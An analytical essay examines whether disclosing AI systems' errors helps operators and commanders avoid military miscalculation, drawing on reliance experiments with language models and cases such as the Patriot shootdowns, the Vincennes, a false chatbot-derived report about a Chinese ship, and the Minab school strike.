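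## Whether the findings hold for language models

Practice and disclosure both require someone to know how the aid fails. Testers can learn this about a detector by running it on a few thousand aircraft they have already identified. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is harder to test because it answers whatever its users ask. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* described the Pentagon's rush to deploy these models anyway. An official at Anthropic, whose models military planners were using, worried that the company had not validated them for compiling target lists. Anthropic also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. It therefore had no error rate for that task to disclose.

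### What differs from a detector

Suppose the air-defence crew also has a language model that summarises radio traffic and intelligence reports about each aircraft. The console's aid can only label an aircraft hostile or clear, so its errors are easy to count. A summary might make nine correct statements and one false one, and leave out the only report that mattered, so two testers could disagree about how many errors it contains. The model's error rate also depends on what the crew asks and how they word it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that users often can't tell whether they or the tool caused a failure.

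A detector's wrong "hostile" label looks the same as a right one. A language model can also give reasons for a wrong answer that read as well as its reasons for a right one, so operators with no time to check the facts may judge the answer by how well the explanation is written.

Operators also cannot rely on their own sense of what is difficult. Language models can summarise vast amounts of text yet fail to count the letters in a common word, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". People tend to expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about these models. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar might assume the friend also constructs sentences well, and people generalise about language models in the same way. An operator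 who has seen a model translate a radio message perfectly might therefore trust it to count the aircraft mentioned in the message.

Different models also make different errors. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A warning that "the model gets visual details of films wrong" would have been accurate for Step 3.5 Flash but mostly misleading for the other three.

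### Errors on easy tasks and on hard ones

If people judge a language model as they would a person, they should rely on it less after a mistake on an easy task than after a mistake on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this in an experiment presented in April 2026, with 577 US adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, depending on the group. For some participants it failed only on the simplest diagrams, and for others only on the most complex. The researchers planted these errors, so the results do not depend on any particular model. Participants then saw a summary that included the tool's error rate, a simple form of error disclosure.

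Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, wrote an instruction for the tool and received 50 cents if the diagram came out right. Under these rules, a person who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success they expect, so bids give a rough measure of that expectation.

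| Errors seen, of 10 | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People who saw more errors bid less, as the older research would predict. But the success rate they had seen differed by 40 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while the chance of success implied by their bids differed by only 12. Participants in the top row may have been cautious partly because they now had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their ability. That does not explain why bids were only a little lower after five errors than after one.

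Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce reliance significantly more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 5 cents, which Anthis and colleagues had chosen beforehand as one that would matter in practice. Errors on easy tasks did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, another case in which questionnaire responses differed from behaviour. An exploratory analysis also found that, among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Soldiers new to language models might react similarly, but the researchers found this difference only after looking at many subgroups.

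These comparisons used average bids, so they measure how much people relied on the tool rather than whether they relied on it for the right diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and more for complex ones. Anthis and colleagues think that the clarity of an error pattern may matter more than whether it looks human. People rely on calculators without hesitation, even though being excellent at arithmetic but unable to speak is not a human pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose telling some participants the error pattern in a later experiment, which would directly test the effect of disclosing specific errors.

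### Uncertainty put into words

A language model can disclose its uncertainty within the answer itself, by beginning "I'm not sure, but". This needs no separate numerical display, and it could work even if nobody can describe the model's errors in general. However, small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's". (The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 responses.) A developer who swapped "pretty sure" for "quite sure", thinking them equivalent, could change operators' behaviour without meaning to.

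Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of doubt improve decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For some, half the answers began with a first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and for others half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

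| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no doubts expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubts | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubts reduced agreement with the AI and significantly improved accuracy. Impersonal doubts also reduced agreement and improved accuracy, but not significantly. Even the first-person group did no better than people who had no AI, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

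The improvement is odd because the researchers attached the doubts to answers at random, so a doubtful answer was as likely to be right as a confident one. Participants given first-person doubts did better partly because they became warier in general. Even when a wrong answer came with no doubt attached, they answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubts. They also had a good way to check answers, by searching the internet, which they did for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

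Such a warning would probably do harm with a more accurate model. In the first-person group, a doubt lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. For impersonal doubts, the figures were 11.7 and 15.2. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted the same way, doubts expressed at random would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the first-person group and 9 in the impersonal group. These rough estimates suggest that results from a 2023 search engine with 50% accuracy do not justify adding doubts to a much more accurate model's answers, unless the doubts fall mainly on its mistakes.

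Whether the findings could hold for language models depends on how well a model's uncertainty tracks its errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with users' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

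The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while users who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. If confidence ratings follow a bell curve, the users' scores correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.3, close to the 0.4 implied by the decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed. Longer explanations made users more confident but no better at spotting errors.

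Steyvers and colleagues then had the models express low, medium or high confidence in words, and looked at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, users' estimates were better calibrated, and users better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But matched wording did not make users more accurate when they answered multiple-choice questions with the model's help. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

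Accuracy improved in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the doubts were random, but not in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where they were informative. The most likely reason is that Kim and colleagues let people search the internet, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge of subjects such as physics. Recognising a doubtful answer helps people only if they can find a better one. The air-defence crew could act on a doubtful summary if they could open the original reports, but knowing it was doubtful would help them little if they had only the summary.

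Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer research has looked more at what people do when a model expresses no doubt.

### The Wharton study and "cognitive surrender"

The study Defense One reported on is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one step while the person still directs the reasoning (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

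In three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered seven questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, not the ten that first comes to mind. Most participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the questions and the obvious wrong one on the rest, with a short rationale each time.

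In the first experiment, participants consulted the model on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the model raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half its answers were wrong. The table shows how often people answered correctly in the first and third experiments.

| | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
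|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates how much the model misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of without help, and people with no AI also got more than half of their answers wrong. If the model affected only those who consulted it, consulting it when it was wrong lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it means that people would have made roughly two-thirds of the errors they followed on their own. In the first experiment, an assistant that was wrong half the time still raised average accuracy from 46% to 51%.

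When Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after each answer, people were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right, so they apparently did not know when it was wrong. Defense One reported that users rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong", but the experiments do not show this. The difference matters for disclosure because information can help people who are unaware of an error, but not people who have noticed it and follow the AI regardless.

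The third experiment suggests that people can learn to notice wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they requested from the model, compared with 20% in the group without incentives or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right ones. By the measure used for the 100-case example, their sensitivity was about 1.2 and the other group's was 0.3. Few disclosures have improved selective reliance that much. The experiment can't separate the effect of incentives from that of feedback, and both probably made people think harder, since their accuracy without AI also rose by more than 20 points. Wrong answers from the model still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points.

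In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time, but when they rejected one, they replaced it with another wrong answer about twice as often as with the right one. Across all the experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer chose the right one nearly three times as often as another wrong one. Rejecting a wrong two-way label leaves only the right one, but an operator who rejects a wrong answer to an open question still has to work out the right answer. Lowering reliance on a language model therefore helps less than the same change with a detector, especially when time is short.

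Participants in this study who rated their trust in AI higher followed more of its wrong answers, whereas the Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict their behaviour. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) dispute the study's theory that AI is a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but the behavioural results do not depend on that theory.

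### The option of not answering

Besides accepting or rejecting a system's answer, operators can often admit that they don't know and look for more information. Marcoccia and colleagues tested how access to a language model affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, using film questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In another, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

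Financial incentives helped a little. Participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, instead of 2%, when they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question. Participants without AI declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

The participants had no way of knowing that the advice was unreliable. This casts doubt on Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that following it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because it was nearly always wrong. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has reason to expect a good answer. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer whenever they think they are more likely right than wrong. Participants who had AI and money at stake reported average confidence of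 about 74, so they were right to answer given what they believed. They were mistaken about the model's reliability, which is the kind of mistake disclosure is meant to correct. No group learned that the model was bad at visual details, so the experiments do not show how many people would have gone back to saying "I don't know" if they had known.

### Whether the older findings carry over

One argument for applying the older research to language models is that the people using them have not changed. Operators have the same few seconds, the same memory and the same reluctance to check advice that is usually right. Much of the evidence fits this argument. More visible errors still reduce use, people still distinguish only slightly between good and bad advice, and feedback on each case still helps. When a search engine displayed doubts at random, the effect on people was much like that of general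 warnings about older aids.

The opposing argument is that disclosing a system's errors helps only if those errors are stable. Anthis and colleagues question how far findings about simpler algorithms extend to tools that take open-ended requests. A predictive value describes a fixed system on a known mix of cases, but a language model may be neither fixed nor used on a known mix. If its next version fails on different questions, operators who have learned the previous version's errors will check the wrong answers.

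Both arguments seem largely right. People probably react to information about a language model's errors much as they do with other systems, but that information is much harder to obtain. An armed force could still get it by keeping one version of a model, restricting it to a few tasks and testing it on those. If each task needed about 400 checked answers, as each of the detector's confidence levels did, a crew that used the model for ten kinds of task would need 4,000 for every new version. That is a lot of work but feasible for extracting call signs from radio transcripts. It is much less feasible for judging an enemy's intentions, where testers may never learn the right answer. A model's internal probabilities could also indicate likely errors. They tracked errors fairly well in Steyvers and colleagues' study, though only on short factual questions, and someone would have to check them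 again after each update.

An experiment could test how much the differences matter. Operators would assess the same aircraft with either a detector that gives a label or a language model that gives the same verdict in a written paragraph. Half of each group would know the conditions in which their aid failed. This knowledge should raise sensitivity about equally in both groups if the older findings carry over, but less with the language model if fluent prose makes operators less likely to use what they know.

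In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw advises researchers to use a live assistant that people can choose to consult, because showing them a ready-made AI answer is not the same. That would make the test more realistic, but operators would ask different questions and see different errors. One compromise would be to run the controlled comparison first and then repeat it with a live model.

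Halfway through the experiment, the researchers would update the aid so that it failed in new conditions. They would tell some operators the new conditions, tell others only that the aid had been updated, and tell the rest nothing. If shifting errors are as serious a problem as the sceptics think, operators who still believed the old description should now accept more wrong answers than those who were never given one. If a bare notice of the update prevented this, developers could safely disclose error patterns that they expected to change. If it did not, armed forces would have to test each update and retrain operators before deploying it.

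## Whether better-informed operators prevent military miscalculation

Testing each update and retraining operators could make an air-defence crew better at catching an aid's errors. An armed force might still attack the wrong target, because the operator makes only one of the judgements that lead to an attack. Other people maintain the databases, write the reports and decide whether to act on them.

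### How an error becomes a miscalculation

An error can lead to an international crisis in five steps, although a crew that believes it is under attack may go through the first four in a minute.

| Step | What happens | How people can lose knowledge of the error |
|---|---|---|
| System output | An aid labels an airliner hostile | Testers never found the fault, or found it and told nobody |
| Operator's judgement | The operator accepts the label | The operator has no time to check, or cannot tell which labels to doubt |
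| Report | Someone writes up the judgement | The writer leaves out the doubt, the source or the use of AI |
| Commander's decision | A commander orders an attack | The commander takes two reports from one source as independent confirmation |
| Other side's reading | A foreign government decides how to respond | It cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate attack |

Nearly all experiments on error disclosure concern the operator's judgement. A better-informed operator can keep a false belief out of a report, but disclosing errors to the operator does not directly affect a commander who reads only the report, or a foreign government that sees only the attack.

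Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, for example because a machine malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but does not know that the act crosses the other side's red line. An operator who understands a system's faults could help prevent accidental escalation but has little influence over inadvertent escalation. Horowitz and colleagues also note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation, so most errors that raise tensions probably end in a diplomatic dispute.

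### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported in 2004 that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little focus on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed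 the label as the aircraft's flight path changed.

Real missiles were also far rarer than friendly aircraft. In its 2005 review of Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false missile tracks alongside nine real ones. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, so parts of the US armed forces knew about that weakness before the war and had not fixed it.

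Disclosure might well have saved the Tornado. A crew who knew that the system's criteria for identifying a missile were broad, and that friendly aircraft often failed to answer identification signals, would have had reason to use more of the minute they had to decide. But they thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting could have killed them. With narrower criteria, they would not have faced that choice. A direct link to headquarters could also have shown them more of what was in the air, but the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

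The loss of the F/A-18 is less encouraging for disclosure, because Patriot units already knew of a fatal error by the system ten days earlier. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit kept its launchers on standby as a precaution but left the system in automatic mode. When its radars showed what looked like a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired without a separate order. Knowing that the system could mislabel targets did not prevent the loss, because the crew also needed to anticipate that automatic mode would fire once the launchers were ready.

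### Correct data aboard the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

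The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this account. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not label the aircraft civilian, because crew members assigned identities themselves. Some reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired.

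Little in this suggests that anyone distrusted Aegis. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible threat, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so the captain relied on crew members to call it out. The crew seem to have misread or misreported accurate data, perhaps because they expected an attack.

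The case shows that failing to use correct data can kill as many people as believing a false label. A general warning that Aegis could make mistakes would not have helped, and might have given the crew another reason to discount what it showed. A specific warning about the identification equipment might have been useful. The equipment picked up replies from whatever area an operator had selected, and the investigators thought that the military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. An operator who knew this could happen would have had reason to query the airliner again. Even so, showing the altitude on the main screen, with an arrow for climbing or descending, would probably have been more reliable than expecting the crew to remember a warning during a battle.

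Iran's government maintained that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to enter their war with Iraq, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire two weeks later. If they did misread the mistake this way, they could as easily have retaliated.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

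All public information about the most recent near miss comes from anonymous sources. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

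Schuler (2026) summarises the accounts of CNN's four sources in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write up the result as a standard intelligence report. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft had already taken off when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

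The Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The published accounts do not identify the chatbot the analyst used or give the wording of the question. Schuler writes that officials who re-examined the intelligence found the mistake, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst.

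One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but this is one person's judgement, and a similar mistake in 1993 angered China without leading to fighting. The United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. No chatbot was involved, so intelligence officers can evidently make this error without one. The greatest danger in 2026 may have come from the plan to board the ship by force rather than from the false report.

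In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that the analyst's mistake looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody outside the military knows whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer and found something that seemed to support it. The analyst probably knew, as most users do, that chatbots make mistakes, so a warning about how often this chatbot misjudges cargo from a manifest would have been more useful than a general warning. Someone would have had to test it on that task, and officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

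The commanders needed disclosure more than the analyst did. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Officials halted the operation when they learned that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion. If the first page had included that fact, someone might have checked the conclusion before the aircraft took off.

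### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

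The official explanation remains unpublished. An independent investigation began in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the first nine months of the war (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The following account of the causes therefore relies on journalists' sources.

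The most detailed account is a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The *New York Times* reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

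Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. The US military selected targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the bombing campaign. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on the software was one of several preventable failures. The others included outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran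 school strike* (2026).

These accounts can both be true, because software can work as its designers intended while its users wrongly assume that someone has checked the data behind its recommendations. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

An accuracy figure for Maven would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. The official database listed the school as a naval facility, so testers who scored the software's recommendations against that database would have counted the school as a correct target. The same database error that led to the strike would have made the software's measured error rate too low.

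Operators would have needed to know that this entry relied on seven-year-old images, or that an analyst had questioned it. Even then, showing the age of the images might not have been enough, since in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments, adding the age of a report did not help people reject wrong suggestions. A rule would be clearer, such as requiring a new image before a strike on any target whose latest image is more than a year old.

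Such a rule would take time and staff. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to investigate each one again. But a force that plans its opening strikes in advance can check the targets before the strikes begin. If 200 of the 1,000 targets relied on old images, and each check took two hours, 50 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. US doctrine already includes a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

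According to Keating, Palantir has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That could catch a contradiction between two databases if the software can search both, but it cannot help if both are out of date.

### Keeping the doubt in the report

In both the false report about the ship and the missed note about the school, doubts did not reach the people making the decision. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where the data came from.

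Leaving a chatbot's uncertainty out of a report can seriously mislead a commander, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 on a route carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot is 20 times as likely to report them when they are aboard as when they are not. The odds that a reported ship has them are 20 to 999, a chance of about 2%. A commander who reads only that the ship "is carrying" components may treat that as close to certain. If a second office asks the same chatbot about the same data and issues its own report, that report adds no new evidence, but a commander who treats the two as independent will calculate odds of 400 to 999, a chance of about 29%.

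The commander can use the 2% figure to compare the risks. Boarding the ship would be worthwhile only if letting a real shipment through were about 50 times as harmful as boarding an innocent vessel. Asking the port of origin about the cargo, or sending a drone for a closer look, could be worthwhile at much lower odds because a mistake would do little harm.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. On its scale, a 2% chance counts as "almost no chance". But an analyst who uses a chatbot may have no good estimate of its error rate to pass on, since nobody knows how often it is wrong about ships' manifests. A report could still identify which statements came from the model, what material the model used and what a person had checked against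 the original documents.

Marking reports "AI-assisted" would be easier, but like any general warning, the mark won't help a commander choose which reports to question once most of them carry it. Officials told CNN that they want AI in "nearly every facet of their work", so most reports could end up marked.

### Training under the Political Declaration

The main international commitment in this area is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. As Kahn and colleagues explain, one provision urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make sound judgements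 in context and to reduce automation bias. In May 2025, a UN group negotiating over autonomous weapons included a similar measure against automation bias in its draft text.

The provision rightly covers people who approve the use of AI as well as operators. But the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know they were relying on AI, so training on its limits would have given them no particular reason to question the report. Training would work better alongside a rule on what reports must disclose.

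"Sufficiently" is also vague. A state could claim to have met the commitment with an hour's lecture on how AI systems fail, even though practice with failures worked much better than a warning in the Berlin experiments. The emphasis on automation bias is understandable after the Patriot and Minab cases, but a course that taught only suspicion would be poor preparation for a crew like that of the *Vincennes*, whose consoles showed accurate data. Trainees should also see cases in which the system is right and their colleagues are wrong.

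### Disclosure between states

States could also tell each other about their systems. Horowitz and Scharre proposed several ways to do this in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including more openness about how armed forces test AI and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled the agreement on the 1972 one between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, under which officers from the two navies met every year to review dangerous encounters.

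Measures of this kind address the last step towards a crisis, when another government must decide whether an attack was a mistake. Suppose US forces had boarded the Chinese ship, found ordinary cargo and blamed a chatbot. China would have had reason to doubt this, because a government that had acted on purpose could offer the same excuse. The explanation would be more believable if the United States had already reported smaller AI errors through an established channel, including some that embarrassed it. As a start, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

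Disclosing a system's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them. Horowitz and colleagues describe how deliberately altered data can make a neural network misidentify an input with high confidence, and how an attacker can corrupt a network's training data. A detailed list of the conditions in which an air-defence aid fails would help a pilot get past it. The list could leak even if an armed force shared it only with its own operators, because thousands of people would need to know its contents.

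The invented console's aid normally misses 5 of 50 hostile aircraft. Suppose it misses half of those that approach in a particular way, and an enemy learns this and sends all 50 that way. The aid will then miss 25. If crews know about the flaw and catch four-fifths of those 25, only 5 get through, whereas crews who don't know about it may let all 25 through. Keeping the flaw from operators therefore protects the force only while the enemy doesn't know about it either, and an enemy can discover it by probing the defences or capturing the equipment.

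This is a good reason to tell operators about a system's errors, but a weaker reason to tell other states. A force could limit the risk of leaks by having the console prompt operators for a second check in the conditions where the aid fails, without explaining why. Governments could tell each other how they test their systems, and could report incidents after fixing the cause, while keeping current weaknesses secret. This partial disclosure would give an adversary less to exploit but also less reassurance, because a government could leave out its most dangerous systems.

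Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are most likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Those states also have the most to lose from revealing a weakness, so other governments may hear least about the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Testing the link with escalation

The laboratory experiments on error disclosure measured only what operators did. Even the West Point survey, which Kahn and colleagues designed with conflict and escalation in mind, ended when the cadet identified the aircraft. These studies provide no direct evidence that informing operators makes escalation less likely. Horowitz and colleagues base their claim that automation bias could raise the risk of escalation on theory and history.

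The historical record is also biased, because errors that operators catch rarely become public. The most famous exception is the 1983 case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged that a computerised warning of a US missile launch was false. He later explained that the warning system was new and not fully trustworthy, which supports the case for telling operators about a system's weaknesses. But he also reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles than the handful on the screen, and that reasoning relied on knowledge of the adversary rather than of the machine.

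A wargame could test the later steps. Teams of officers would receive the same report about a suspicious ship, but only some teams, chosen at random, would be told that a chatbot had inferred the cargo and that nobody had checked. Some of the reports would have to be true, to show whether disclosure also stopped teams from intercepting real shipments. Other teams would play the foreign government after a mistaken boarding, and half of them would already have received notices of earlier AI errors. The researchers would count how many teams ordered a boarding, chose a simpler check first, or retaliated.

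Each team would supply only one decision, so the study would need many teams. If disclosure cut the share of teams that boarded an innocent ship from 80% to 40%, researchers would need about 23 teams of five in each group, or 230 officers in total, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If it cut the share only to 70%, they would need nearly 300 teams in each group. Starting with individual officers would require fewer people, because each could read a dozen reports and say what they would do about them.
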